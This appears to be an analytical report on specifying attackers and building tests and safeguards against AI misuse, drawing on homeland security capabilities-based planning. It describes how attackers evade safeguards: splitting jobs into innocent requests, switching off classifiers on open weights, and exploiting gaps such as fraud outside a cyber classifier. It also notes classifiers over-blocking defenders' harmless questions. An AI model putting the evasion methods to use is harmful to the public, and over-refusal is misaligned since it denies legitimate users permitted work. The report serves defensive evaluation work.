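A tester can use Magic's description to decide whom to recruit, how long to give them and how much they can spend. A single scale is too crude to describe this attacker, who has the skills of a good student but can spend a million dollars, the whole budget of an OC3 operation with ten experienced professionals. Magic is less exact about biological weapons, where it mentions only an expert or a non-expert.

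"Low to medium resourced" could mean an attacker with $1,000 or $1 million. Companies may have more exact unpublished definitions, but outsiders can't check a test against those. This also makes some of their other promises hard to verify. Microsoft, for example, promises to take account of the resources available to attackers when drawing out a model's abilities, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done so without knowing which attackers it means.

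The survey could cover only companies that had published a framework. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly said nothing publicly about the attackers they expect. Open-weight developers have the most need to identify likely attackers correctly before release.

At least one of the twelve, Anthropic, has changed its description since April. In 2025, its higher threshold for weapons concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By the time of the survey, Anthropic's example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised the threshold again on 26 May 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the newest in METR's *Published company policies*,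 refers to a "well-resourced team".

That phrase would be as vague as the ones it replaced without its footnote, which gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Another footnote gives an example of the baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With these details, testers can choose suitable participants and know what to compare them with, although they still have to guess the team's size and how much time it has.

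### Fixing the attacker before the test

Zhang wants companies to publish all six attributes in their frameworks and explain, for each new model, how the tests matched them. An independent body would audit the attributes and explanations and keep a public register of profiles, each dated before anyone saw the results. The idea comes from medicine and economics, where researchers register what they will measure before a trial begins so that they cannot pick whichever measure looks best.

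AI developers face the same temptation. A company that finds a 2 per cent success rate just before a planned release could decide, perhaps sincerely, that a realistic attacker has only five tries. A dated profile would at least show that the company decided this after seeing the result.

One objection is that the profiles would be arbitrary. Zhang bases the money tiers partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers are based partly on how long intruders stay in a computer network before being detected, a median of 14 days in 2025. This period depends on the defenders' alertness as well as the attacker's patience, so it is a poor guide to how long a test should last. AI may also change how much money and time an attack takes.

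These are good reasons to revise the tiers, but leaving the attacker vague does not make the test less arbitrary, because somebody still has to decide how long participants get and how many tries the model has. If the company publishes an attacker budget of $50,000, critics can argue that it should be $500,000, whereas a label like "well-resourced" is much harder to dispute.

A more serious objection is that fixed plans go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. These are convincing reasons not to fix the tasks in advance, but they are weak reasons not to fix the description of the attacker. In the same revision, the company replaced some testing rules, such as spending 1 per cent of computing on drawing out a model's abilities, with a general requirement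 to match the effort expected from attackers. Testers can't follow that requirement until someone has described the attackers.

Companies can avoid part of the problem by testing for the most a model could do. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* does this by estimating the upper limit of the risk with the tools that would be available in the planned release. If the model can't do the task even then, weaker attackers with the same tools presumably can't get it to either. If it can, the company still doesn't know whether the model would help a novice or only a team as capable as its own, and those may call for different safeguards. The upper limit also depends on the time and resources the testers use. Meta plans to report both, which would help readers judge which attackers the results apply to.

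Published profiles might also help attackers. If a company announces that it tests only against people with less than $50,000, a richer group learns that nobody has tested what it could do. It learns little else from the profile, and RAND's scale has been public since 2024. The proposed register is riskier because it would show which tiers the tests had covered and where the gaps were. Zhang accepts that some details would need redacting. These should probably include the gaps, with auditors holding the full version.

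Registration also can't stop a company from choosing a weak attacker. Developers know how their last model performed, so they can often guess which attacker profile the next one will pass. Outside involvement would help, and CSIS recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinate work on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Companies could also report results for attackers slightly stronger and weaker than the one they chose. When these attackers differ in how many tries they get, this would take almost no extra work, since testers who have measured the success rate on each task can calculate the result for five, 35 or 100 tries.

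## Finding what all scenarios need and what only some need

Once planners have chosen their scenarios and described the attackers, they can compare the scenarios in a table with a column for each scenario and a row for each thing the defenders might have to do or supply. They then mark which scenarios need each item. Shared requirements have marks in every column, and threat-specific ones have marks in only one column or a few closely related ones.

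In this invented example, a region is preparing for four emergencies. Surge beds are hospital beds beyond those in normal use. A radiological device is a bomb that scatters radioactive material. Decontamination means cleaning harmful substances off people and equipment.

| Requirement | Pandemic | Chemical release | Radiological device | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge beds | 4,000 | 900 | 300 | 1,500 |
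| Public warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decontamination | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Antidote | – | Yes | – | – |
| Vaccine | Yes | – | – | – |
| Rescue from collapsed buildings | – | – | – | Yes |

All four emergencies need beds and warnings, two also need decontamination, and only one needs the antidote. A region that bought only what all four need could do something useful in every emergency, but victims of the chemical release would reach hospital still contaminated and find no antidote there.

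### How many emergencies at once

The region needs 4,000 beds if emergencies come one at a time, since the beds that cover the pandemic can also serve the other three. It needs 5,500 if an earthquake could strike at the pandemic's peak. British defence planners call the question of whether emergencies can overlap "concurrency", and it affects every row with quantities.

To size a row, planners list the combinations of emergencies they want to be ready for, add up the needs within each combination and take the largest total. If *r*ₛ is the number of beds that scenario *s* needs, and *A* is one of the combinations, then

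beds needed = the largest value, over every *A* on the list, of Σ *r*ₛ for the scenarios in *A*

| Most demanding combination on the list | Beds needed |
|---|---|
| Pandemic alone | 4,000 |
| Pandemic and radiological device | 4,300 |
| Pandemic and chemical release | 4,900 |
| Pandemic and earthquake | 5,500 |
| All four | 6,700 |

The last figure is about two-thirds higher than the first, even though every line uses the same casualty estimates. Planners could refine the estimate for the chemical release without changing the requirement, unless they expect the release to overlap with the pandemic.

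How long each emergency lasts affects which overlaps are worth listing. Suppose the pandemic's peak lasts three months and serious earthquakes happen once every 20 years on average. The chance of an earthquake during the peak is then about one in 80. Two emergencies that each fill the hospitals for only a week are much less likely to coincide by chance.

However, one emergency can cause another, as when an earthquake breaks open a chemical store, and an attacker can wait until the hospitals are full. The earthquake and the chemical release together need 2,400 beds, fewer than the pandemic, so the combination doesn't raise the bed requirement. But it changes the decontamination row, because the teams would have to work with blocked roads and damaged hospitals.

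*Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005) describes how Britain's Ministry of Defence plans for simultaneous operations. Its planners first work out what each operation requires, then compare these requirements with the combinations of operations that British forces should be able to run at the same time. One such combination was a medium-sized operation, a small long-running one and a small one-off intervention. The ministry therefore has to state openly which operations it assumes could coincide, and critics can dispute that assumption separately from the scenarios.

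Concurrent emergencies can also be hidden within a single scenario. An American planning scenario from 2004 had anthrax attacks on three cities, followed two weeks later by attacks on two more. A planner who used this scenario as written and assumed one emergency at a time would still be preparing for five attacks.

### Shared requirements with a threat-specific part

The label "shared" describes the row, and it can mislead people about the quantity. Only some of the 4,000 beds would be useful in every emergency:

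| Beds | Emergencies that would use them |
|---|---|
| First 300 | All four |
| Next 600 | Pandemic, earthquake and chemical release |
| Next 600 | Pandemic and earthquake |
| Last 2,500 | Pandemic only |

More than half the beds are needed only for the pandemic. If planners halved their pandemic estimate, the region would need 2,000 beds instead of 4,000, while halving the other three estimates would change nothing. The case for all 4,000 therefore depends on the pandemic estimate, even if an official defends it by saying that every emergency needs beds.

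The wording of a row matters just as much. "Treat casualties" has an entry in every column, while "treat chemical poisoning" has an entry in only one, though both could describe the same doctor's work. Planners can make almost any need look shared by describing it vaguely, or specific to one threat by describing it in detail. A sensible test is whether the same staff and equipment could do the job in each scenario. Beds in an open ward would work for both an earthquake and a chemical release, but a pandemic may require isolation rooms, in which case open-ward beds and isolation beds need separate rows.

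Hales and Chouinard (2011), in *Implementing Capability Based Planning within the Public Safety and Security Sector*, reviewed the defence experience for Canadian officials who wanted to use the method in civil emergencies. They concluded that the most pressing difficulty was agreeing on categories of tasks and working out which people and equipment belong to which capability. A single scheme for everyone had proved impractical. They saw advantages for civil agencies in defining capabilities by activity instead of outcome, chiefly because this makes responsibilities clearer.

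### Fifteen scenarios for a whole country

The largest attempt to build such a table began in December 2003, when President George W. Bush ordered the new Department of Homeland Security to set a national goal for preparedness against all hazards. The department borrowed capabilities-based planning from the Pentagon, along with a version of Davis's diagram of the process.

The columns were the 15 National Planning Scenarios from the Homeland Security Council, a White House body. Twelve were attacks and three were natural disasters (an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane). Caudle's thesis *Homeland Security and Capabilities-Based Planning* (2005), which follows the programme's first two years, reports that the council considered 15 the minimum needed to test the full range of responses. The council left out industrial accidents, transport accidents and common natural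 disasters because responders already had tested plans for them, or because the 15 scenarios would cover what those events would require.

For the rows, the department held a workshop in June 2004 and then drafted a list of tasks for every scenario except the cyber attack. It merged these lists into a Universal Task List, removing duplicates. Working groups used the tasks to define capabilities, such as mass vaccination or search and rescue. Each capability consisted of plans, organisation, staff, equipment, training and exercises.

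A merged list of tasks gives police officers, doctors and engineers a common vocabulary. But it can replace the table only if it also records which scenarios each task came from. Otherwise, readers can't tell which tasks all scenarios need and which only some need.

The list was also very long, with about 1,800 tasks supporting 36 capabilities by April 2005. In September 2007 the Department of Homeland Security published two documents that both listed 37 capabilities but differed on the number of tasks. The *National Preparedness Guidelines* (2007) gave about 1,600, and the *Target Capabilities List* (2007) gave nearly 4,800. Presumably the counts reflect different versions or levels of detail.

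To make the list usable, the department identified the critical tasks, those without which the whole response would fail. Caudle reports that in an early trial using a home-made bomb scenario, officials estimated that responders would have to perform about 1,100 tasks, of which 71 were critical. A city could realistically train for 71 tasks.

According to the guidelines, the programme also found that most of the tasks were common to many or all of the scenarios, and to other events that the scenarios did not cover. This supports planning from a varied set of scenarios, though the share of common tasks depends partly on how broadly the drafters worded them.

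### From a scenario to a number of beds

The medical surge capability is an example of how the department turned scenarios into quantities. The working group based its figures on a detailed study of the pandemic scenario, which was the most demanding, and then checked the other scenarios for anything it needed to add.

The resulting target was 500 surge beds per million people for infectious disease. Once planners fix one number in the table, it can determine several others. For example, a city of a million would need ten temporary units of 50 beds. Each unit needs a team of at least 19 people for each 12-hour shift, from a doctor and six nurses to a patient transporter, so ten units working day and night need 20 teams, or at least 380 people, before allowing for days off or sickness.

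The target of 500 beds per million people is harder to trace. In the worst case, the pandemic scenario puts 733,000 patients in hospital on a single day. The United States had about 300 million people in 2007, so this is more than 2,400 patients per million, nearly five times the target. Hospitals could make room in other ways, such as discharging everyone who was not critically ill. But the planning table lists the 733,000 patients and the 500 beds side by side without a calculation connecting them, so readers can't check whether the target follows from the scenario.

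The targets for other casualties again raise the question of whether emergencies happen at the same time. In one place, the Department of Homeland Security expects hospitals to cope with, for every million people, 50 chemical poisoning cases, 50 burn or trauma cases, and 50 radiation cases. In its final table, it sets a single target of 50 beds per million for all "other treatment". That is enough if only one of these emergencies happens at a time, but hospitals would need 150 beds per million if all three happened together.

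The department's figures for ambulances show why planners have to work out each column separately:

| | Home-made bomb | Radiological device |
|---|---|---|
| People injured | 500 | 270 |
| Share needing an ambulance | Half | Half |
| Patients to carry | 250 | 135 |
| Trips per ambulance | Two | One |
| Ambulances needed | 125 | 135 |

The radiological device injures about half as many people but needs more ambulances, because an ambulance that has carried a contaminated patient can't go straight back for another. If planners had scaled the requirement by the number of injured, they would have sent 68 ambulances instead of 135.

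### A set weighted towards terrorism

Many state and local officials objected that the scenarios focused too much on terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security replied that this was deliberate, because the country had much less experience with terrorist attacks than with natural disasters, and the extra terrorism scenarios were meant to make up for that.

This is a good reason to study more attacks when looking for tasks that nobody has thought of, but a poor reason to treat the resulting set as a guide to how often a capability will be useful. According to Caudle, Canada's defence department counts how often its scenarios require each type of capability. Near-duplicate scenarios can distort such a count. In the invented table, two of the four scenarios require decontamination. The American set had four chemical scenarios, and if the invented table also had four chemical releases instead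 of one, five of its seven scenarios would require decontamination. It would then look like something most emergencies require, even though the region faced the same dangers as before.

The bed requirement, by contrast, would stay at 4,000 if emergencies happened one at a time, because extra columns change a maximum only if one of them exceeds it. Planners with a lopsided set can therefore trust quantities based on the largest need more than rankings based on how often a need appears.

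Caudle reports that many critics favoured building capabilities for more probable disasters and making them easy to expand, instead of preparing for terrorism and assuming this would cover everything else. Towns would buy what they could afford and were likely to use, and regional or federal teams would add to it in a catastrophe, when local services would soon be overwhelmed anyway. This seems right for beds, shelters and public warnings, but less so for the specialised rows. A town that can quickly add beds still can't expand a stock of antidote it never bought, and whether to buy one depends on cost and warning time.

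Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, the month Caudle's article appeared. The 15 scenarios already included a major hurricane, so the country's difficulties can't be blamed on the lack of a hurricane scenario. A later review found the catastrophe plans of the states and 75 of the largest urban areas inadequate. The department used lessons from Katrina and this review in its 2007 guidelines, but kept the 15 scenarios.

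### Unclear rules for the lists

Caudle also found no explicit rules for deciding what went on the lists or how to arrange them, so the arrangement changed from draft to draft. The first draft, in mid-2004, grouped tasks by function, such as prevention and response. By August the department had regrouped them by level of responsibility, from national strategy down to the site of the incident, and in April 2005 it regrouped them by mission. A city that had matched its plans to one draft had to start again with the next.

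Defence ministries had faced the same problem and written rules. Australia admitted a task to its list of joint military tasks only if:

- it needed two or more of the armed services
- it was likely to last
- it was essential to an operation

Each task could also appear only once at any level of command, and the smaller tasks under a heading together had to include everything the heading covered. Caudle thought the department could easily adopt rules like these. Under a rule against duplicates, for example, drafters would have to check whether a new task was already part of an old one.

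Some planners disagreed, because real teams rarely fit into one category and a fixed hierarchy has to change whenever priorities do. An ambulance crew, for example, may carry out triage, transport and decontamination on the same call. But planners can assign a crew to several tasks and still list each task only once. If a task is listed twice, the requirement can look larger than it is, and planners may pay for the same task twice.

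### States and cities as reviewers

State and local governments employ most of the people who would respond to a disaster, but the department treated them more as reviewers than as partners. It had consultants write long drafts and then asked these governments for comments, often at very short notice. Officials blamed the deadlines in the president's directive, which required only that they consult the states.

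Caudle reports that most participants at an October 2004 workshop supported having a national goal, but many thought the process was badly flawed. They feared that the task lists would be too large to use and that every town would have to prepare for attacks that most towns would never face. Some also worried that a published list would become a legal standard, so that victims could sue a town for failing to perform a listed task.

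The department answered that each place should choose only the tasks suited to its role. One of its officials later conceded that the department should have spent more time explaining why it had chosen the method. By 2007 it reported that more than 1,500 federal, state and local officials and over 120 national associations had taken part, though these counts are a poor measure of how much participants were able to change.

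It also described the targets as ideals, not orders. The working groups had instructions not to let current resources limit their thinking about what a major event would need. This is a useful way to discover requirements, but it leaves someone else to fit them to a budget. The targets were not entirely voluntary, however, because from the 2006 financial year states applying for homeland security grants had to show how their spending related to them.

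Not every place had to own everything, since neighbours could lend each other equipment and staff. How much this saves depends on how many places need help at the same time. Suppose ten regions like the one in the invented example agree to share their beds. If earthquakes hit one region at a time, and patients can reach hospitals in the others, the ten regions need only 1,500 surge beds between them for earthquakes. A pandemic would fill the wards in all ten at once, so they would need 40,000. Lending therefore works well for local emergencies but hardly at all for a national one, and it is a national emergency that sets the bed requirement.

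### No dates, and no easy way to update

The 15 scenarios all described an event happening now. Caudle contrasted them with Canada's defence planning, which covers three overlapping periods: the next five years, five to 15 years ahead, and ten to 30 years ahead. Planners carry out existing plans in the first period, look for better ways to provide known capabilities in the second, and ask whether they will need different capabilities in the third. She warned that a government that doesn't plan across such periods may buy equipment that suits next year's emergencies but is obsolete in five years.

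In the table, this would mean a separate set of columns for each period. A row that is threat-specific today might be shared or empty in ten years. Planners could then delay a purchase needed only in later periods.

The department promised to revise the scenarios periodically, but in 2012 researchers were still looking for a good way to do it. Tyszkiewicz, McCleskey and Miller (2012) suggested in *Updating the National Planning Scenarios* that writing a robust set may be a "wicked problem", a planning term for a problem that no formula can solve because people judge the answers by different values and aims. They recommended revising the set repeatedly and letting federal, state and local governments adapt it to their own needs.

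That is sensible advice, but if the scenarios change every year, a state can't easily tell whether its preparations have improved or the new scenarios are easier. Planners could avoid this by keeping a few scenarios unchanged for comparison.

### Letting each place choose its scenarios

In 2012, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the department, moved towards local choice with its Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment. States and large cities pick the threats that concern them most, describe how each would affect their area, and set a target for each capability. For example, a coastal city can plan for a hurricane, and an inland city can plan for an accident at a chemical plant.

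This keeps the rows of the national table and lets each place choose its own columns. It addresses the complaint that one set of scenarios cannot suit everyone, and it makes outdated scenarios easier to replace. But the results are harder to add up. If one state sizes its surge beds for an earthquake and its neighbour for a pandemic, the sum of their targets is not what they would need together in either event. FEMA would have to ask both states about the same scenario to learn their combined need.

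The rows had also changed, because by then the government had replaced the 37 target capabilities with a new list of "core capabilities". The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches each old capability to exactly one new one, but acknowledges that a few old capabilities did not fit neatly under any new one or could have fit under several. For those capabilities, comparisons of preparedness before and after the change are therefore uncertain, even where actual preparedness stayed the same.

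Bradley, an emergency manager in Philadelphia, found in *Applying the THIRA to Special Events* (2018) that FEMA's process broadly matched Davis's framework but that many local governments lacked the skills to carry it out. The paper cites a 2014 study by An and colleagues at Texas A&M University, in which many jurisdictions said they made no other assessment of risk and capability and did this one mainly because federal grants depended on it. They would have preferred a simpler process designed locally.

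Bradley's remedy is to practise on large public events, such as political conventions. City agencies already have to plan for these together, often for six to 12 months, and they find out soon afterwards whether they had enough of what they needed. But these events are rare and move from city to city, so a team may learn the method once and never use it again. Smaller events that a city runs every year would give its planners more practice, although Bradley rated them lower because they attract less money and less attention from senior officials.

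## Shared and threat-specific tests and safeguards for AI misuse

AI developers who need detailed chemical and biological scenarios can model them on the homeland security planning scenarios, according to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that could also help someone do serious harm.

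The guidance is voluntary and apparently still a draft. NIST released this second version in January 2025, adding appendices on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons. NIST accepted comments until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. No final version seems to have followed. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the draft as still active in August 2025.

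NIST asks developers to draw up a list of threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile names:

- the people or groups who might misuse the model
- the chain of tasks they would have to complete to cause harm
- how much the model's abilities matter to each task
- the harm that could result

A threat profile is a scenario plus a rating of the model's relevance to each task, which developers use to decide what to test. If an attack takes eight tasks and a model could plausibly help with three, the tests should concentrate on those three. The attacker would still have to complete the other five without the model's help.

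NIST also wants developers to explain how they chose their profiles and why they cover enough threats. It notes that one AI capability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would use newly found software flaws differently. But it gives no procedure for varying the details within a profile. A developer could therefore follow the guidance, write three profiles with every detail fixed, and still repeat the Pentagon's mistake with its two regional-war scenarios.

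### What changes between a biological attack and a cyber attack

The two appendices start from the same kind of profile and end up with very different tests.

| | Chemical and biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States, organised violent groups, lone scientists, small groups with little expertise | States, criminals, sellers of access to networks, political "hacktivists" |
| How AI could add to the harm | By lowering technical, practical or psychological barriers | By allowing more attacks, more successful attacks or more attackers |
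| Past attacks | Few, so the baseline is hard to estimate | Many, with published figures on their cost |
| Realistic tests | Usually need a laboratory and a harmless substitute | Often possible on isolated computers |
| Outside partners | Companies that make DNA to order, laboratories for hire | Software makers and network defenders |

In a cyber test, the model can attack real software with known flaws, or work its way through a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The test harms nobody, and a computer can often score the result. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, runs ranges of increasing difficulty.

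A fully realistic biological test could create the danger it is meant to measure, so testers use a harmless substitute, a single step of the process, or written questions. These are safer, and written questions are also much cheaper, but each adds the assumption that success in the test predicts success in the real task. NIST recommends that experts check this assumption and that testers use several substitutes rather than one.

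Cyber and biological attacks also scale differently. Once someone has automated a step in a cyber attack, they can repeat it thousands of times without hiring anyone. However good the advice, a biological attacker still needs equipment, materials and time in a laboratory. Cyber profiles therefore must account for the number of attacks as well as the worst one, while biological profiles mostly concern rare events with very high casualties.

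NIST recommends much of the same procedure for cyber misuse and for misuse involving laboratory work. It tells developers to start from what attackers can already do without the model, match the testers' skills and resources to the attacker's, and make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities. Developers should then try to break their own safeguards and keep watching for misuse after release. A company can write one procedure for both subjects and probably use many of the same people to run it, but it needs different experts for each, and a cyber range can't be used to study laboratory work.

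### How companies get from a scenario to a test

Meta's staff, with outside experts where needed, start by identifying a catastrophic outcome and then write threat scenarios that could lead to it. They work out which model abilities would make each scenario possible and monitor those abilities during development. The scenarios distinguish between states and other attackers, and between attackers with high and low skill.

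Meta uses general tests, which are useful for many scenarios, to decide which models need more specialised ones. If a model becomes good enough at writing code, for example, the company would typically go on to test whether it could help with cyber attacks. NIST suggests a similar order, with cheap automated tests first and more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Skipping the later tests saves money, but it is safe only if a poor result on the general test reliably means that the model also lacks the dangerous ability.

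The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives more detail on the steps in between. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It advises companies to begin with the worst plausible outcomes, partly by studying past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017. They should then:

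1. divide the attack into stages
2. state what tools, skills and resources the attacker needs
3. find the stages where attackers usually get stuck
4. ask whether a model could get them past those stages
5. choose tests of the abilities involved

Companies that have used threat scenarios to plan their cyber evaluations mostly worry about two: a model significantly helping people with little cyber expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and an AI system carrying out an entire attack without human help. The first scenario calls for an uplift trial, because the result depends on what a person can do with the model. The second calls for a cyber range with no human operator. A company that ran only one of these tests would learn little about the other scenario.

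The company policies generally don't address the most skilled and best-funded attackers, although the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they could do the most damage. These attackers may gain less from a model than novices do, but a small gain for a team that can already get into a power company's network may matter more than a large gain for someone who can't.

Matching tests to threats is the weakest step. The Forum gives the example of linking a threat to a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs faults in real software. A high score probably indicates a good deal of knowledge about how to break software, but it doesn't measure the ability to move through a defended network unnoticed. NIST considers tests like this most useful for comparing models. A new model that scores lower than one already in public use is unlikely to be much more dangerous,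 but a higher score alone can't show how much the danger has risen.

### Sorting the measures into two lists

The scenario table from emergency planning also works for AI misuse, with attacks as columns and tests and safeguards as rows. Five measures look like candidates for the shared list, but part of each still depends on the attack.

| Measure | What every scenario can use | What depends on the scenario |
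|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Confirming who the customer is | Proof of a good reason: a university post for a virologist, a client's permission for someone testing a network |
| Account bans | A way to cut somebody off | How much evidence is enough |
| Monitoring | Records, alerts and reviewers | What sets off an alert, and what the reviewers need to know |
| Protection of model weights | Limits on staff access, defences against theft | How capable a thief to plan for |
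| Incident response | Named staff, regular drills, authority to restrict the model | Whom to call: a DNA supplier or a software maker |

The candidates for the threat-specific list are biology uplift trials, cyber ranges, filtering of specialist training data, and classifiers trained on one subject.

A different sorting appears in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance. It groups current practice by where in a model's life it applies:

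- *in the model itself:* filtering the training data, and further training afterwards
- *in the service:* monitoring, and control over who gets access
- *in company decisions:* tests before release

Some safeguards are partly shared and partly threat-specific. Training a model to refuse requests, for example, uses the same technique for every subject, but someone who knows chemistry has to decide which chemistry requests it should refuse. A company that budgets for refusal training as a single shared item may leave out the cost of that expertise.

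Every scenario requires some protection of the model's weights, and the most demanding one determines how much. NIST thinks that basic access restrictions and user checks can manage many chemical and biological risks, since they keep out unsophisticated attackers. A company worried only about those attackers may not need the strongest protection for its weights. Some cyber attackers, possibly including states, could break in and steal the model. A company facing both kinds of attacker has to buy the higher level of security, and it should assign the extra cost to the scenario in which a state-backed attacker steals the model.

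A shared measure such as monitoring can also work much better in one scenario than in another. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to spread a dangerous agent over a large area, so such a request stands out. But a fraudulent email can look just like an ordinary business email, and someone looking for flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them. An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look innocent. NIST recommends monitoring each account's behavior over a longer period, which should catch some of these split-up jobs, but it expects developers to still have trouble telling attackers from security researchers.

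Filtering training data is more clearly specific to one threat, because a developer can leave out material about dangerous viruses without affecting what the model learns about networks. However, NIST notes that the model may work out some of the missing material from related biology, that someone who steals the weights could train the model on that material afterwards, and that vaccine researchers lose a useful assistant.

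### A trial that applies to one threat

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models help beginners with computer-based biology problems. (This Zhang is not the one who classified attackers.) The trial ran in 2025 with 57 participants in two groups.

Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science worked for two months on six sets of written questions. They alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under the two conditions. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models, and most did a single long task from one of two further sets. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to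 13 hours for the longest task.

Participants with AI could use several models and compare the answers. The main ones were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through, but only 11 per cent of participants used it. Participants with AI could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the internet and writes reports. The other participants had to avoid all AI, including the AI summaries in Google's search results.

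With AI models, people's accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent after statistical adjustment, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers. The increase is large, but about four in five answers were still wrong with AI.

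People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One of the biology programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

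The two groups did about equally well on the long virology task. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some of the models refused to help.

Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the beginners had an advantage, because they often had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same time.

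The models alone often did better than the people using them. On questions about molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, while beginners with models averaged 25.3 per cent. Participants evidently weren't getting everything they could from the models. Someone with more practice might do better, so a trial with ordinary users can underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve. But some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, which many real beginners lack.

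In the trial, 89.6 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The figure does suggest that safeguards rarely got in the way, but it comes from what participants wrote about their work. It can't show how often a safeguard should have stopped a request, especially since an honest biology student might ask many of the same questions.

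### What the trial could not measure

Participants in this trial did no laboratory work, so the results can't show whether a beginner could obtain materials, handle them properly or notice that an experiment had gone wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested some of this with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, such as using a pipette and growing cells, that together modeled part of the work of producing a virus. They had no teacher or written procedures. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and the models had no safety classifiers to block answers.

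Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to support a conclusion. People with models seemed to get further before they failed. They also did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, though chance can't quite be ruled out. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

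Together, the two trials suggest that in mid-2025 AI helped much more with knowledge than with practical work. A company that had run only the computer trial might conclude that beginners with AI are close to being experts, or that AI barely matters if it had run only the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial is the better guide for a complete beginner, though the computer trial may be better for an attacker who has good laboratory skills but lacks knowledge.

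The models in both trials are now about a year and a half old, so neither result sets an upper limit on what current models can do. The participants also worked alone, with no need to avoid suspicion and no wish to hurt anyone. The trials are threat-specific because neither provides evidence about ransomware.

### How much a cyber classifier covers

Safeguards for one subject can cover less than their names suggest. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four categories.

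| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware, sabotaging a water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its security | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding software flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

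These classifiers don't cover general financial crimes, or fraud and scams that involve no malware or other cyber activity. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the activities on its out-of-scope list, and that it doesn't consider others harmful. Meta, by contrast, counted widespread damage from large-scale fraud as a cyber outcome in the policy that the Frontier Model Forum compared with others. A planner's table with a row labelled "cyber classifier" needs a note on whether that includes fraud, or the table may show fraud as covered when it isn't.

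The high-risk category shows how a shared safeguard can partly replace a specialised one. Professional security testers do the work in this category every day, and its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission. A classifier can't verify either from the request alone. Anthropic plans to keep blocking such work until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. Better identity checks would let it relax the classifier for those customers without also helping criminals.

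Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5's classifiers than for those of earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The classifiers should miss fewer attacks, but they also block more harmless questions from defenders. A company that sizes its classifier from attack scenarios alone will overlook this problem, because those scenarios don't include defenders.

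### What happens when anyone can download the model

All of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where nobody checks their identity, reads their requests or closes their accounts. They can also switch off any classifier that comes with it.

The scenario parameters should therefore include the method of release. Adding it to a table with one biological and one cyber scenario gives four columns. "Hosted" means that people use the model only through the developer's own service.

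| Measure | Biology, hosted | Cyber, hosted | Biology, open weights | Cyber, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, account bans, monitoring | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Protection of weights after release | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Incident response | Yes | Yes | Limited | Limited |
| Biology classifier | Yes | – | – | – |
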